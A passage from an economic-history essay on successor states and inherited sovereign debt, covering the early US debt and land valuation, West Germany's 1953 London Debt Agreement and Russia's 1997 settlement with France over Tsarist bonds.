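Grubb gives a larger role to land. The states had ceded their western claims to the Union, which held about 164 million acres by 1790 and had pledged the proceeds of any sales to paying the debt. He values this land at $117 million, using the price of a large sale in 1792. Interest-bearing debts, including those of the states, came to about $75 million, so the government was solvent. If it had also owed the $80.5 million of paper money at face value, it would have been insolvent. This would explain how the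 country could gain excellent credit without repaying all its war debt, since lenders could see that the government was able to pay what it still acknowledged.

Grubb thinks the design of the new bonds helped keep the two debts separate. The government promised bondholders interest rather than repayment of principal, so people holding notes that bore no interest could not point to others who were getting their principal back. But a simpler reason for paying only interest is that the government could afford little more. Grubb himself observes that bonds without a repayment date required the least tax revenue.

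His valuation of the land is also generous. By 1800 the government had sold fewer than 1.3 million acres, less than 1% of its holdings, for about $1 million. Nobody knows what the rest would have fetched, and a rush to sell it would have driven down the price. At the 30 cents an acre that Hamilton used, the land was worth only $49 million. Nor can the land explain the timing of the recovery. The Union already held almost as much land in 1787, and a few months later its certificates were selling for less than 12 cents on the dollar. At most, the land reassured lenders once taxes were covering the interest.

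Grubb's point about the paper money is stronger, and it supports the view that a successor can refuse some debts without losing its credit. The refusal damaged trust mainly in the kind of debt that Congress had refused. Hall and Sargent find that Americans distrusted federal paper money for decades, while federal bonds sold well. By 1790, however, the notes had been trading at a small fraction of face value for ten years, so most of the loss had already happened. Lenders might have reacted differently to a sudden refusal to pay debts that people still expected to collect.

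### Separating the tax power from the decision to pay

Suppose that lenders see a probability q that the government will use its surplus to pay them. The debt is then worth

q × s ÷ r

The Constitution raised the surplus available to pay debts (s) by giving the government the power to tax, and the Funding Act may have raised the probability of payment (q) by showing that the government intended to pay. The Confederation's debts would be worth 52 cents on the dollar with a surplus of $2.24 million and a 75% probability of payment, or with a surplus of only $1.68 million and certain payment. As with Venezuela's bonds, the price alone is not enough to distinguish ability to pay from willingness to pay, and both probably rose between 1788 and 1791.

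The period from April 12 to late July 1790 comes closest to separating the effect of the new federal taxes from that of assumption, because the government had the taxes but the House had refused to assume the state debts. Federal certificates rose from 35 to almost 42 by the start of July, although they should have fallen if lenders had treated assumption as a test of the government's good faith. Perhaps investors expected a compromise, or thought that a Union with fewer debts would have more money for its own creditors. The price then jumped to 52.50 by August 6, but the Funding Act had just settled the terms for federal and state debts together, so the jump does not isolate the effect of assumption either.

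The case is evidence of why a successor might choose to pay. Hamilton wanted cheap loans in wartime and creditors who would defend the new government. New England wanted relief from its debts, and members of Congress from the Potomac region wanted the capital there. Congress had been considering Hamilton's arguments about credit since January, but assumption did not have enough votes until he and Madison made a deal over the location of the capital.

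## West Germany in 1953: the London Debt Agreement

The American Congress was free to leave the states' debts alone, but West Germany had less choice about the German Reich's debts because the occupying powers wanted it to accept them. Hitler's government had stopped paying most of the Reich's foreign creditors in the 1930s. In London in 1953, West Germany agreed to terms that cut its foreign debts by about half, and it paid the rest on time or early.

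### The debts and the default

Germany had taken on most of the older debts in the 1920s, when it owed reparations for the First World War. *Financial Vergangenheitsbewältigung* (Guinnane 2004) describes two international loans that arose from these reparations. The Dawes Loan of 1924 raised about 800 million marks to steady the economy after hyperinflation, and the Young Loan of 1930 raised 1.2 billion as part of a plan to reduce the yearly reparations. German states, cities and firms also borrowed heavily abroad for their own purposes. Cities alone took almost 12% of all foreign loans issued in the United States between 1924 and 1929.

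The Nazi government defaulted in stages. From July 1933 it paid bondholders half their interest in foreign currency and half in certificates that they could sell for half their face value, so someone due 100 received 75. In 1934 it stopped payments on the Dawes and Young loans, then resumed them to British holders after Britain threatened to retaliate. It also made special arrangements with Switzerland in return for trade concessions. Even a regime with no interest in its reputation paid creditors whose governments could retaliate or offer trade concessions.

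After 1945, West Germany came to owe the Allies for food, fuel and part of its aid under the Marshall Plan, the American program for rebuilding Europe.

West Germany had little basis for refusing these debts as odious. The Nazi dictatorship was responsible for the default, but it had not taken on most of the debt. Elected governments had accepted the Dawes and Young loans, though under pressure, and cities had spent much of their borrowing on transport and other public works.

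### Why Bonn accepted the debts and East Germany did not

Germany split into two states in 1949. In October 1950 the Allied High Commission (1950), through which the United States, Britain and France supervised West Germany, wrote to its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer. The three powers regarded his government in Bonn as the only one that could speak for Germany, and therefore the only one entitled to the Reich's rights. They asked it to take on the Reich's prewar foreign debt as well, which it could hardly refuse if it wanted to inherit the Reich's standing.

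East Germany came to regard itself as a new state rather than a continuation of the Reich, and did not accept the debts. Its newspapers described the London settlement as a deal among war criminals, cooked up on Wall Street. East Germany also had less to gain by paying, since the Western powers offered recognition and credit only to West Germany.

Besides the Reich's own debts, Adenauer accepted West German responsibility for the debts of Prussia, a state the Allies had abolished, and for interest that had fallen due on Austrian bonds while Germany ruled Austria. West Germany also promised to make sure that private German debtors paid, although a successor state has no general duty to do so.

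The Allies had made these undertakings a condition of greater independence. John McCloy, the American High Commissioner, had told the Germans in 1949 to expect no more private loans until they dealt with the old debts. In 1950 an Allied study group considered how to revise the Occupation Statute, which set out the powers the Allies kept. The US State Department's *Report of the Intergovernmental Study Group on Germany* advised the Allies to change nothing until Bonn had given its undertakings, including one on debts.

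Adenauer gave that undertaking on March 6, 1951. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, agreement on its wording allowed the Allies to issue the documents they had prepared. The same day, they revised the statute to let West Germany conduct most of its own foreign relations, and nine days later it opened a foreign ministry. Guinnane writes in an article for VoxEU, a website on economic policy, that full sovereignty also depended on settling the debts.

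The Germans did bargain over the wording. In their letter, the Allies had conceded that the terms for the prewar debt should reflect West Germany's general situation and reduced territory. In his reply, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Exchange of Notes* (1951), Adenauer added "its capacity to pay", and the Allies confirmed this understanding, which later became the basis for reducing the debt.

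Adenauer had less success with German property that other countries had seized during the war. A committee of the Bundestag, the West German parliament, wanted a second letter preserving the hope of recovering it. *The United States High Commissioner for Germany (McCloy) to the Secretary of State* reports that Allied officials doubted their governments would accept such a letter. The published exchange does not include one.

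Adenauer could not have refused the debts without prolonging the occupation, so his acknowledgment is weak evidence that states pay to protect their reputations. He may have wanted to pay anyway. He argued that the world would not trust the German economy until Germany visibly took its old obligations seriously. In December 1951 he also agreed to large payments to Israel and Jewish organizations, to the disgust of his finance minister. Guinnane cites research showing that the Western powers had not pressed him to do so. But a moral debt to the victims of genocide is different from a debt to bondholders, so this is only limited evidence that he would have paid the bondholders without pressure. Guinnane thinks the case fits both the reputation view and the view that states pay because creditors have power over them.

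### The bargain in London

Hermann Abs, a banker who had worked closely with the Nazi regime, led the German delegation. He argued that foreign currency was the real limit on repayment. A government can tax its citizens in marks, but foreign creditors want dollars or pounds, which a country can earn only by selling more abroad than it buys. Abs wanted creditors to treat this surplus as the limit on all German payments abroad, public and private. Even a profitable company that could easily repay its loans therefore qualified for relief. This also put the creditors in competition, because any money one received was unavailable to the rest.

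The United States offered to cut its claim for repayment of postwar aid from $3.2 billion to $1.2 billion, according to Guinnane's VoxEU article. Britain and France made smaller concessions. All three governments required Germany to reach a satisfactory settlement of its prewar debts in return, according to a UK Treaty Series (1959) text. The American offer left Germany more foreign currency to pay private bondholders, and a US senator complained that taxpayers were giving up money so that bondholders could be paid.

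Guinnane explains this generosity mainly by the Cold War and Germany's importance to the European economy. The American government wanted a prosperous ally against the Soviet Union. It spent $50.4 billion on defense in 1953, so giving up $2 billion was a cheap way to strengthen that ally. Britain, France and Greece were receiving American aid, which gave them good reason to cooperate. Private bondholders had less influence. The historian Stephen Schuker points out that the Dawes and Young loans were supposed to rank ahead of the Reich's other debts. By ignoring that promise, the American government made investors bear part of the cost of its new policy toward Germany.

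The Bundestag at first rejected the agreement. Many members resented the terms for repaying French aid, which seemed to imply that France had run its occupation zone well. The Bundestag approved the agreement in a second vote, after what Guinnane calls "brutal American pressure".

### What the creditors received

The agreement, signed on February 27, 1953, reduced the debts as follows, in billions of marks.

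| Debt | Amount claimed | Amount agreed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prewar | 13.5 | 7.5 | 44% |
| Postwar aid | 16.2 | 7.0 | 57% |
| Total | 29.7 | 14.5 | 51% |

The West German government was to pay 11 billion of the total, and private debtors the other 3.5 billion.

Prewar creditors lost more than the table shows, because the negotiators counted only about 2.6 billion marks of unpaid interest. Guinnane calculates that simple interest of just 3% a year since 1934 would have come to nearly 7.7 billion. Adding that to the 13.5 billion makes the reduction in the prewar debt about 65%.

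Much of the reduction came from setting aside gold clauses, which promised lenders the original gold value of their money. The United States had devalued the dollar against gold in 1933, so a gold clause on a $100 bond would have required Germany to pay about $169 in 1953. The agreement instead generally valued the debts in current dollars. This cost American investors about 40% of their claims, but it protected holders of loans in currencies that had lost almost all their value, such as the Italian lira.

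The new terms also lowered interest rates and allowed more time to repay. The Dawes Loan's rate fell from 7% to 5.5%, and its final date moved from 1949 to 1969. The Young Loan's rate fell from 5.5% to 4.5%, and its final date moved from 1965 to 1980. If an American who wanted a 7% return exchanged a $100 Dawes bond for a new one that would repay the whole principal in 1969, the new bond was worth about $86 to him. His haircut was 49% of the $169 due under the gold clause, before counting unpaid interest.

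For the first five years, Germany paid mainly interest. This came to 567 million marks in 1953, when its trade surplus was 708 million. From 1958 it owed 765 million a year in total.

Sources disagree about how closely these payments depended on exports. In a draft study of the agreement, Galofré-Vilà, McKee and colleagues (2016) report that debt payments could not exceed 3% of export revenue. Guinnane reports that Germany obtained only the right to ask for consultations if it had trouble making payments. By his account, Germany had asked for an "escape clause" that would let it reduce or stop payments if its trade balance deteriorated, but the Allies refused because Germany might then hold back exports to avoid paying. Exports grew so fast that the question never mattered in practice.

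The settlement treated Germany's creditors differently. Adenauer's letter had proposed to deal in particular with claims whose settlement would normalize relations with other countries. The agreement postponed claims arising from the Second World War, including reparations, until a final peace settlement. The 51% reduction excludes this postponement, which may have been worth more than everything else in the agreement. After the First World War, the Allies' first bill for reparations had been 132 billion marks, more than four times all the debts under negotiation in London.

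### Interest that waited for reunification

Abs's delegation argued that West Germans should not have to pay the whole debt of a country they only partly governed. As a compromise, the agreement deferred some of the unpaid interest until Germany reunited. Bondholders received certificates that they could exchange for new bonds if that happened. The debtor could hardly have used this condition to avoid payment, since no West German government would have given up reunification to save such a small sum.

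The negotiators used certificates because they did not want a tradable bond whose price would be a daily "thermometer" of the chances of reunification. Investors traded the certificates anyway, at about 8% of face value in the early 1970s, and the German debt office bought many of them cheaply. The deferred claims had been worth about 1 billion marks in 1953, but by 1990 only 240 million remained. Germany issued the promised bonds and paid them off over twenty years. The Moscow Times (2010) reported the final settlement in October of that year.

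By then nobody was occupying Germany, and it had possible grounds for refusing. The agreement did not define reunification clearly, so Germany could have argued that reunification was incomplete without the territory it had lost to Poland and the Soviet Union. It could also have asked to renegotiate. But the payments were tiny compared with the cost of rebuilding the east, and a state may keep a promise like this simply because breaking it would save so little. Claiming that reunification was incomplete would also have alarmed Germany's neighbors by reopening the question of its borders.

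Germany's earlier payments are better evidence of willingness to pay. If it had accepted the debts only to end the occupation, we would expect it to have looked for ways to pay less after becoming sovereign in 1955. Instead it repaid many of them early, and within about a decade it owed roughly a sixth of the original amount. The United States still had some leverage because West Germany relied on American troops for its defense, but that can hardly explain why Germany paid early. It more likely did so because it had more foreign currency than it needed and its central bank thought early repayment would ease tensions over trade imbalances in Europe.

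### Spending, yields and inflation after the agreement

*The economic consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2019) is the main statistical study of the agreement's effects. It combines figures from the German central bank's monthly reports with records of public spending in 14 categories from 1948 to 1962. Spending per person on health, education, housing and economic development grew at about the same rate as other spending before 1953 and much faster afterwards. In the paper's 2016 draft, the share of spending in these categories rose by about 1.65 percentage points relative to the others.

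They also estimated what Germany would have spent without debt relief by building a "synthetic Germany" from 15 other countries, including Britain, France and Japan. They gave each country a weight (w), chosen so that the weighted average resembled Germany before the agreement in exports, income per person, population and inflation. The estimated effect in any later year is

effect = German spending − (w₁ × spending in country 1 + w₂ × spending in country 2 + …)

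By this method, German public spending might have been 17% lower without the agreement. But the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that set Germany apart after 1953. Adenauer promised more social spending before the election that September, for example, and the country was taking in large numbers of refugees from the east.

It is also unclear what would have happened without the agreement. Germany had been paying almost nothing on its prewar debts, so the agreement increased its payments. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues therefore compare it with Germany having to start paying the full debt. If the alternative was continued default, the agreement left Germany with less money to spend, at least at first. Knowing the final bill may still have encouraged spending. The finance minister, Fritz Schäffer, had delayed social reforms until the country settled its debts.

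The evidence on yields appears in the 2016 draft but not in the published study. In June 1951, when talks with the creditors began, ten-year German bonds yielded 3.14 percentage points more than American ones. The gap fell to 2.51 points a year later and to 1.83 in June 1953. If investors expected to lose half their money in a default and cared about no other risk, they had lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of default from about 6% to 3.5%.

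Most of this fall came before the agreement took effect in September 1953, so neither the payments nor the lower debt burden can have caused it directly. The timing is equally consistent with investors responding to evidence that the government intended to settle and with their expecting creditors to forgive much of the debt, which would make the rest safer. Germany had also begun to run large trade surpluses with its European neighbors in 1951, which would have reassured investors even without the talks. And foreigners could hardly buy German bonds at the time, because the old defaults and strict currency controls kept Germany out of international markets. The yields therefore mainly reflect the opinions of Germans, who were also judging the risk of inflation. After 1953 the gap widened again to between 2 and 3 points.

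Germany gained access to credit but was slow to use it. The 2016 draft puts its new foreign borrowing between 1953 and 1964 at 15 billion marks, about as much as the agreement had canceled, but more than 6 billion of this was German securities that foreigners bought from 1960 onward. The published study finds that Germany took on no significant foreign debt until it raised the value of the mark in March 1961. The earlier benefits were more modest. Abs recalled that foreign firms became readier to sell to Germany on credit, and the government began to relax its currency controls soon after the agreement took effect. If Germany paid in order to borrow again, it made little use of its renewed access to credit for several years.

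The study also finds that prices rose more slowly in Germany after 1953 than in other Western countries. Debt relief may have helped by reducing Germany's need for foreign currency, but there were likely other causes. The mark had already settled at 4.2 to the dollar around 1950, and inflation from the Korean War was fading.

The synthetic comparison covers only public spending and revenue, not growth. The economy was already growing by about 8% a year between 1950 and 1952, and Galofré-Vilà and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say precisely how much the agreement added. Growth has often sped up in other countries after debt write-offs, but few of them were growing this fast beforehand.

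### The Marshall Plan and the currency reform

The Marshall Plan and the 1948 currency reform both came before the London talks and could explain some of the same recovery. West Germany received about $1.4 billion in Marshall aid, less than Britain or France. But the plan also protected Germany from its creditors, because the United States asked the other recipients not to press their claims until Germany had repaid its own share of the aid. The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl considers this debt relief the financial core of the plan, and the London agreement made it permanent. On this view, the agreement and the Marshall Plan are not really rival explanations for the recovery.

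The currency reform replaced the Reichsmark with the Deutsche Mark, converted most savings at 6.5 new marks for every 100 old ones, and wiped out the government's domestic debt. Without the reform, the new state would have had to pay interest on Hitler's war borrowing as well as on the debts settled in London. Economic historians Barry Eichengreen and Ritschl credit both the reform and the London agreement for West Germany's advantage over Britain, which saved at a similar rate but had to spend much of its foreign income on old debts.

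The reform also wiped out almost everything Germans had lent to the Reich, while foreign bondholders recovered a large part of their principal. If states pay because their own citizens own the debt, we would expect the reverse. But the Allies carried out the reform before West Germany had a government, so it is weak evidence of whom a free successor would have chosen to pay.

### Acknowledgment or relief?

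Some Germans thought the acknowledgment mattered more than the relief. The *Industriekurier*, a business newspaper, wanted West Germany to assume the whole debt so that the division of the country would not damage its reputation as a borrower. But in 1953 a promise to pay everything would have been hard to believe. At 5%, interest on 29.7 billion marks would have been almost 1.5 billion a year, more than twice the trade surplus. The agreed payments were within the surplus, so lenders had reason to think Germany could make them.

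The Allies would not have negotiated relief on debts that Bonn denied owing, and McCloy had ruled out new private loans until Germany dealt with the old ones. Yet the acknowledgment does not seem to have reassured investors much by itself. Adenauer's letter became public in March 1951, but the 2016 draft dates the fall in yields to June, when creditors and debtors met to discuss terms. Investors may have expected the letter for months, so the timing is only slight evidence that the prospect of relief mattered more.

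The relief became less important as the economy grew. By 1968 the yearly trade surplus was 18.4 billion marks, more than half of the original debt. Germany could easily have paid in full by then, so lenders would have taken continued default as a refusal to pay. The relief probably did more for Germany's credit in the early 1950s, when lenders doubted that it could pay, but the acknowledgment and the record of early repayment probably did more over the following decade.

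## Russia in 1997: the settlement with France over Tsarist bonds

Russia took almost eighty years to settle with France over the Tsar's bonds, whereas West Germany came to terms with its foreign creditors eight years after the Second World War. In the 1997 settlement, Russia agreed to pay at most two cents on the dollar. It had already sold new bonds abroad by then, so regaining access to the bond market can't have been its only reason for settling.

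### Why repudiated bonds kept half their value

On February 8, 1918, the Soviet government published a decree annulling the Tsarist state's debts, including all foreign loans. France had the most to lose. Oosterlinck (2004), in *Why Do Investors Still Hope?*, reports that French investors held 40% to 45% of Russia's sovereign debt, and that Russian securities made up about 4.5% of French private wealth. The French government had helped sell the bonds since the 1890s to strengthen ties with Russia. In 1919, the French government registered claims from 1.6 million investors.

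Oosterlinck follows the price of one widely held bond, a 5% issue of 1906. Rumors of the decree briefly pushed it from 56% of face value to about 51% in January, but it traded at 55% the day after the decree. It never fell below 45% in the next two years, and in October 1919 it reached 62.5%. Trading was thin, and for months at a time holders could hardly sell large amounts. The prices therefore overstate what holders could have raised, but they were still remarkably high for a bond the debtor had repudiated.

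Oosterlinck's explanation is that investors hoped someone other than the Bolsheviks would pay. If the Bolsheviks lost the civil war, a new Russian government would probably honor the debt. Admiral Kolchak, who led the anti-Bolshevik "White" forces in Siberia, promised to do so in November 1918. States that broke away from Russia, such as Poland, might owe a share, as the states that left the Ottoman Empire had in 1878. France might also pay, since it had reimbursed its citizens for about half of what they invested in the bonds of Maximilian, the emperor whose debts Mexico repudiated in the 1860s.

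The third hope was partly fulfilled, since France paid the interest on the Russian bonds until April 1918 and let holders exchange some of them for French ones. British investors expected much less from their own government. Wartime controls kept investors from buying the bonds in one city and selling them in the other, and prices in Paris and London diverged.

If rescue by any of the three would have made the bond worth 80, a price of 55 implies that investors saw about a 69% chance of rescue. No rescue came, but their expectation may still have been reasonable. Economists call this a peso problem, in which a price reflects an event that people had good reason to expect but that never happened.

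The price of the bonds broadly followed the fortunes of the White armies. Rumors of a counter-revolution raised it by 8.7% in April 1918, while Kolchak's promise added only 1.6%. When the Soviets first offered to discuss the debt, in December 1918, the price rose by about 9% in a week, but their later offers hardly moved it. These prices are weak evidence of the Soviet government's reputation, because most of investors' hope of repayment depended on its defeat or on payment by others.

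### Soviet offers to pay in return for loans

The Soviets went on making offers through the 1920s. In 1921 Georgy Chicherin, the foreign commissar, wrote that "no people is bound to pay for the chains it had borne". He nevertheless offered to recognize the prewar debts in return for loans and full diplomatic recognition (Denza and Poulsen 2023, *Settling Russia's Imperial and Baltic Debts*).

An international conference in Genoa discussed the debts in 1922. The Allies claimed 65 billion gold francs, and the Soviets claimed 125 billion in return for damage from Allied troops and blockades during the civil war. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, proposed canceling part of the war debts and waiting ten years for payment on the prewar ones. He thought British business would be satisfied if the Soviets merely acknowledged their debts. The Soviets refused, and so did France, which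 feared that bargaining would weaken the principle that states must pay what they owe.

In 1924 Britain's Labour government signed a treaty that envisaged a loan to the Soviets once they had settled with British claimants. The government then fell, and its Conservative successor refused to ratify the treaty. France recognized the Soviet Union that year but reserved its citizens' claims, and its own talks with Moscow also failed.

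Under such terms, the creditors would have financed their own repayment. If Britain had lent 100 and its bondholders had received 20, the Soviet government would have come out 80 ahead immediately, so even a government that meant to default on the new loan would have accepted. The Allies therefore had reason to ask for acknowledgment of the old debts before lending. Lienau found that some American banks were interested in lending anyway. Those banks, however, had no old claims of this size to protect.

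The Soviets also did not seriously try to separate odious debts from legitimate ones. In talks with Britain in the early 1930s, they demanded details of every claim. Denza and Poulsen think they did so because they knew few holders had the papers, rather than to learn how the Tsar had spent the money. The Soviets also maintained that the Soviet Union had inherited the Tsar's gold abroad but not his debts. Denza and Poulsen conclude that the Soviets used the idea of odious debt mainly for leverage in negotiations.

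### The British settlement of 1986

Britain obtained a settlement before France did. In the 1980s, falling oil prices led the Soviet government to seek more foreign loans, and it wanted to sell bonds in London. The Treasury and the Bank of England would not let it issue bonds in sterling until it had dealt with the Tsarist debts. The Soviet government proposed new talks in August 1984, and the two governments signed an agreement on July 15, 1986.

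The Soviet Union paid the claimants nothing from its own funds. Britain compensated them from Tsarist deposits that London banks had held since the revolution, and gave Moscow £2.65 million of the deposits to encourage a settlement. In return, the Soviets gave up the rest of the deposits and dropped a claim of £2.05 billion for Britain's part in the civil war. British government lawyers had privately concluded that the intervention was illegal, so Britain had its own reason to settle.

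Successful claimants received £62.4 million, or 55% of the face value of their bonds and property. Denza and Poulsen estimate that this was about 2% of what Russia had owed British investors, after adjusting for inflation.

Britain had suggested nearly the same bargain in 1939. By the 1980s it controlled access to a market that the Soviets wanted to enter, which fits the view that creditors' power makes successors pay. But Britain was withholding credit, so the case also resembles the reputation view. The two views differ over whether lenders themselves distrusted a government that had not paid the Tsar's debts. Many apparently did not, and the barrier in London was official policy. The Soviet Union had still paid the French bondholders nothing, yet Storchak reports in *Russia's Role in Evolution of Paris Club* that its foreign debt rose from $31 billion in 1985 to almost $97 billion in 1991.

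### The agreement with France

French bondholders had to wait for new money from Moscow. Mikhail Gorbachev promised in 1990 that the Soviet Union would reimburse them, and Russia repeated the promise in a 1992 treaty with France, but neither government paid. The French and Russian finance ministers signed a memorandum on November 26, 1996, and the two governments concluded a fuller agreement on May 27, 1997.

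Russia agreed to pay France $400 million in eight half-yearly installments. France gave up the right to present or support any French claim dating from before May 9, 1945, whether for bonds or for seized property. The Moscow Times' *France Moves to Settle Tsarist Debts* lists the claims Russia dropped in return. Russia had sought compensation for the French intervention in its civil war and had claimed two lots of gold. The Bolsheviks had sent the first to Germany under the peace treaty of 1918, and it later passed to France. The second consisted of imperial reserves that the Bolsheviks' opponents had seized and sent to France.

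Neither side conceded that the other was right. *«Remboursement» des emprunts Russes* (De Vauplane, 1998) quotes a clause under which the payment did not confirm that any of the claims was legally valid. The French government has described the payment inconsistently. In January 1998, it told a deputy that the $400 million did not result from setting French and Russian claims against each other (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 6824*), but in 2013 it called the sum the balance of those claims (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 25015*).

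Adenauer had to acknowledge Germany's debts before creditors would discuss relief, whereas Russia could pay without admitting that the repudiation had been wrong. Its prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, still presented the deal as a matter of principle, telling journalists that paying one's debts was "a matter of honour" and that Russia would always pay what it owed (Dejevsky, 1996, *France closes golden deal on Tsarist bonds*).

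### How little Russia paid

The bondholders claimed about $30 billion, including unpaid interest since 1917, according to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1996). The $400 million settlement was 1.3% of that. Because Russia paid in installments over several years, the settlement was worth only about $340 million at the start, or 1.1% of the claim, assuming a 10% annual discount rate.

France set up a commission, the Commission du suivi, to advise on dividing the money. In its report, *Emprunts russes*, the commission used a narrower measure that left out interest after the repudiation but included shares and seized property. It valued everything in 1914 francs and converted the total into about 125 billion modern francs, or $20 billion, of which Russia paid 2%.

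The haircut was therefore 98% or 99%, even deeper than Iraq's. In another answer recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the government said France could not have hoped for more, given the state of Russia's budget. Russia was short of money, but that can hardly explain why it owed nothing more once its economy recovered. France could have asked for a small payment at first and larger ones later, as Germany's creditors had.

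Even so, the settlement was worth far more than investors had expected. Russian securities on the Paris exchange sold for an average of 30 francs in November 1996. The French census later counted about nine million securities, and their share of the settlement came to roughly 260 francs each. Buyers evidently had little faith in the promises of 1990 and 1992.

### What Russia wanted in return

In November 1996 Russia was preparing its first international bond issue since the revolution. French holders of tsarist bonds took out advertisements in the *Financial Times* warning that Russia had not honored the 1992 treaty, and they complained to the credit rating agencies. Rodgers (1996), in *French step up campaign over tsarist bonds*, quotes the Russian deputy prime minister, Alexander Livshits, as saying, "We want from the outset to look respectable". His aides nevertheless rejected the bondholders'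 demand, insisting the matter was between the holders and the French government.

French investors had used this tactic successfully before. After Portugal repudiated a defeated king's bonds in 1834, they organized a boycott that made new Portuguese loans hard to sell in Paris, and Portugal settled in 1891. The holders of Tsarist bonds kept Russia's new issue from trading in France, but Russia sold $1 billion of bonds elsewhere the week before it signed the memorandum, about twice what it had planned. Investors may have expected a deal, since Livshits had said in October that one was close, but they did not wait for it to be signed.

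Euromoney's *The Russians are here* explains that Russia first had to reschedule the Soviet Union's unpaid loans from banks and governments, which it did in 1995 and 1996. Lenders thus did expect Russia to deal with inherited debts, but they cared more about debts that were a few years old and owed to large institutions that might lend again than about the Tsarist bonds.

The 1997 agreement did open the French market. It required France to lift its ban on new Russian bond issues, in place since the end of the First World War, although the French finance minister still had to approve each issue. Access to the market was probably not worth $400 million by itself. Russia raised about $4.2 billion from three issues: its first Eurobond, a German-mark issue in March 1997, and a ten-year dollar issue later that year. If access to French buyers had cut the interest on that much new borrowing by one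 percentage point, Russia would have saved $42 million a year. Over ten years, the saving would have a present value of about $260 million, less than the $340 million cost of the installments. Russia would have paid that much for market access alone only if it expected to borrow much more or to save more on each loan.

Russia's larger aim was to join the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments that negotiates jointly with debtor states. Russia had taken over the Soviet Union's foreign loans as well as its debts, and on paper other countries owed it about $150 billion, but it was collecting very little of this. The Club works by consensus, so France could obstruct Russia's entry. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia, France Agree on Tsarist Debt Settlement* described the Tsarist debts as the last obstacle. The Club accepted Russia in principle less than a month after the May 1997 agreement,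 and Russia joined that September.

Paris Club membership obliged Russia to forgive much of what its debtors owed, with initial discounts of 35% to 80%. The largest discounts were for countries that had bought their weapons only from the Soviet Union. But Russia expected to collect more of what remained. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Joins Paris Club* (1997) reports that Anatoly Chubais, the first deputy prime minister, predicted that yearly receipts would rise from between $150 million and $200 million to between $500 million and $700 million. His forecast implied at least an extra $300 million a year, while the settlement with France cost $100 million a year for four years.

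The money did not arrive on that scale. Storchak, who was then a deputy finance minister, puts receipts from debtors at a little over $1.5 billion in Russia's first nine years as a member, or about $170 million a year. That is no more than Chubais said Russia was collecting before it joined. The two figures may not count the same things, and receipts might have fallen if Russia had stayed outside, so membership could still have increased what Russia collected. Some analysts had warned that Russia might receive less than it expected. In RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997), the economist Brigitte Granville called membership more of a diplomatic gain than a financial one. But when Russia's leaders made the decision in 1996 and 1997, they expected hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and a seat among the creditor powers was attractive in itself.

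Becoming a creditor also gave Russia a reason to defend the rule it had broken, that governments honor their predecessors' debts. Many of its debtors had changed regimes since the Cold War, and Storchak complains that they would not deal with debts their earlier rulers had run up, often for arms. Russia would have been in a weak position to object if it still refused to pay the Tsar's creditors.

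### How France divided the money

The French census found 315,219 holders. Speculators had bought large numbers of the old bonds cheaply, so France faced a version of the dispute between Hamilton and Madison. The commission considered paying only the heirs of the original investors but decided that almost nobody could prove descent from someone who had held a particular bond in 1918. It proposed a flat sum for every holder plus a payment in proportion to the claim, up to a ceiling.

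The commission illustrated the idea with the following figures, in modern francs. France's December 1999 law drew on the commission's recommendations, though the actual amounts may have differed.

| Holding | Value of the claim | Payment | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond of 500 gold francs | 10,000 | 1,992 | 20% |
| 5 average securities | 74,800 | 3,612 | 4.8% |
| 50 average securities | 748,000 | 20,442 | 2.7% |
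| 500 average securities | 7,480,000 | 76,742 | 1.0% |

France could favor small holders because, unlike Hamilton, it was distributing Russia's money and was not putting its own future bond sales at risk.

The holders kept their bonds and their legal claims against Russia. France had only promised to stop supporting those claims, and its highest administrative court ruled in 2003 that the agreement had no direct effect on private individuals. The claims have so far been worth little. In 2005 the Paris Court of Appeal dismissed a suit for about €350 million plus 82 years of compound interest. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Russia in Dismissal of €350 Million Claims by French Holders* (2005), an account by Russia's own lawyers, the bonds had financed a strategic railway in the Caucasus. The court held that the Tsar's government had guaranteed them as a sovereign act in the public interest,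 so Russia was immune. Russia had paid $400 million to settle with the French state, the only claimant with any power over it.

### Whether the payment showed that Russia was reliable

The payment was tiny and late. In the signaling model, even a small settlement can restore credit if an unreliable government would refuse to match it, but an unreliable Russian government would also have paid. Leaders who expected to lose power in three years and did not care what happened afterwards would have paid France $300 million in that time, while expecting to collect at least $900 million more from Russia's debtors. Lenders could therefore learn little about Russia's patience from its decision to settle.

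Russia's default in August 1998, eleven months after it joined the Paris Club, supports this to some extent. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Paris Club Debt and U.S. Interests* reports that servicing the foreign debt in full would have taken 80% to 90% of expected federal revenue, so even a willing government would have struggled to pay. But Russia still chose to keep servicing the foreign debts it had contracted itself and to stop servicing most of those it had inherited from the Soviet Union. It became the first Paris Club member to fall behind on debts to other members.

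Russia apparently kept paying the Tsar's debts, however. Denza and Poulsen date the final payment to 2000, when eight half-yearly installments beginning in 1997 would have ended. Each installment was only $50 million, and stopping might have reopened a dispute that Russia had just settled.

A later episode shows more clearly the outside pressure that kept Russia paying its predecessor's debts. In January 2001 the prime minister, Mikhail Kasyanov, announced that Russia would pay only $1.6 billion of the $3.6 billion in Soviet-era debt due to Paris Club members that year. The International Monetary Fund indicated that it would not approve a new program. Germany made full membership of the G8 group of leading powers conditional on payment, and Sweden, which then held the European Union's presidency, set the same condition for supporting Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The rating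 agency Standard & Poor's ruled out an upgrade. President Vladimir Putin overruled Kasyanov and promised to pay in full.

Only the last of these threats was about Russia's reputation among private lenders, and the agencies seem to have cared about some inherited debts far more than others. By 2006 Russia had repaid its Paris Club debts early with the help of high oil prices, and all three leading agencies rated its bonds investment grade. Russia received those ratings without paying the holders of Tsarist bonds anything more. According to the Assemblée nationale, the bondholders petitioned the European Parliament to make the agencies take the old default into account.

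## Successors that paid some creditors and not others

Russia paid the French state, which could have kept it out of the Paris Club, and offered holders of Tsarist bonds nothing more. Other successors have also paid some creditors and refused others, and their choices help distinguish between the two main explanations of why successors pay.

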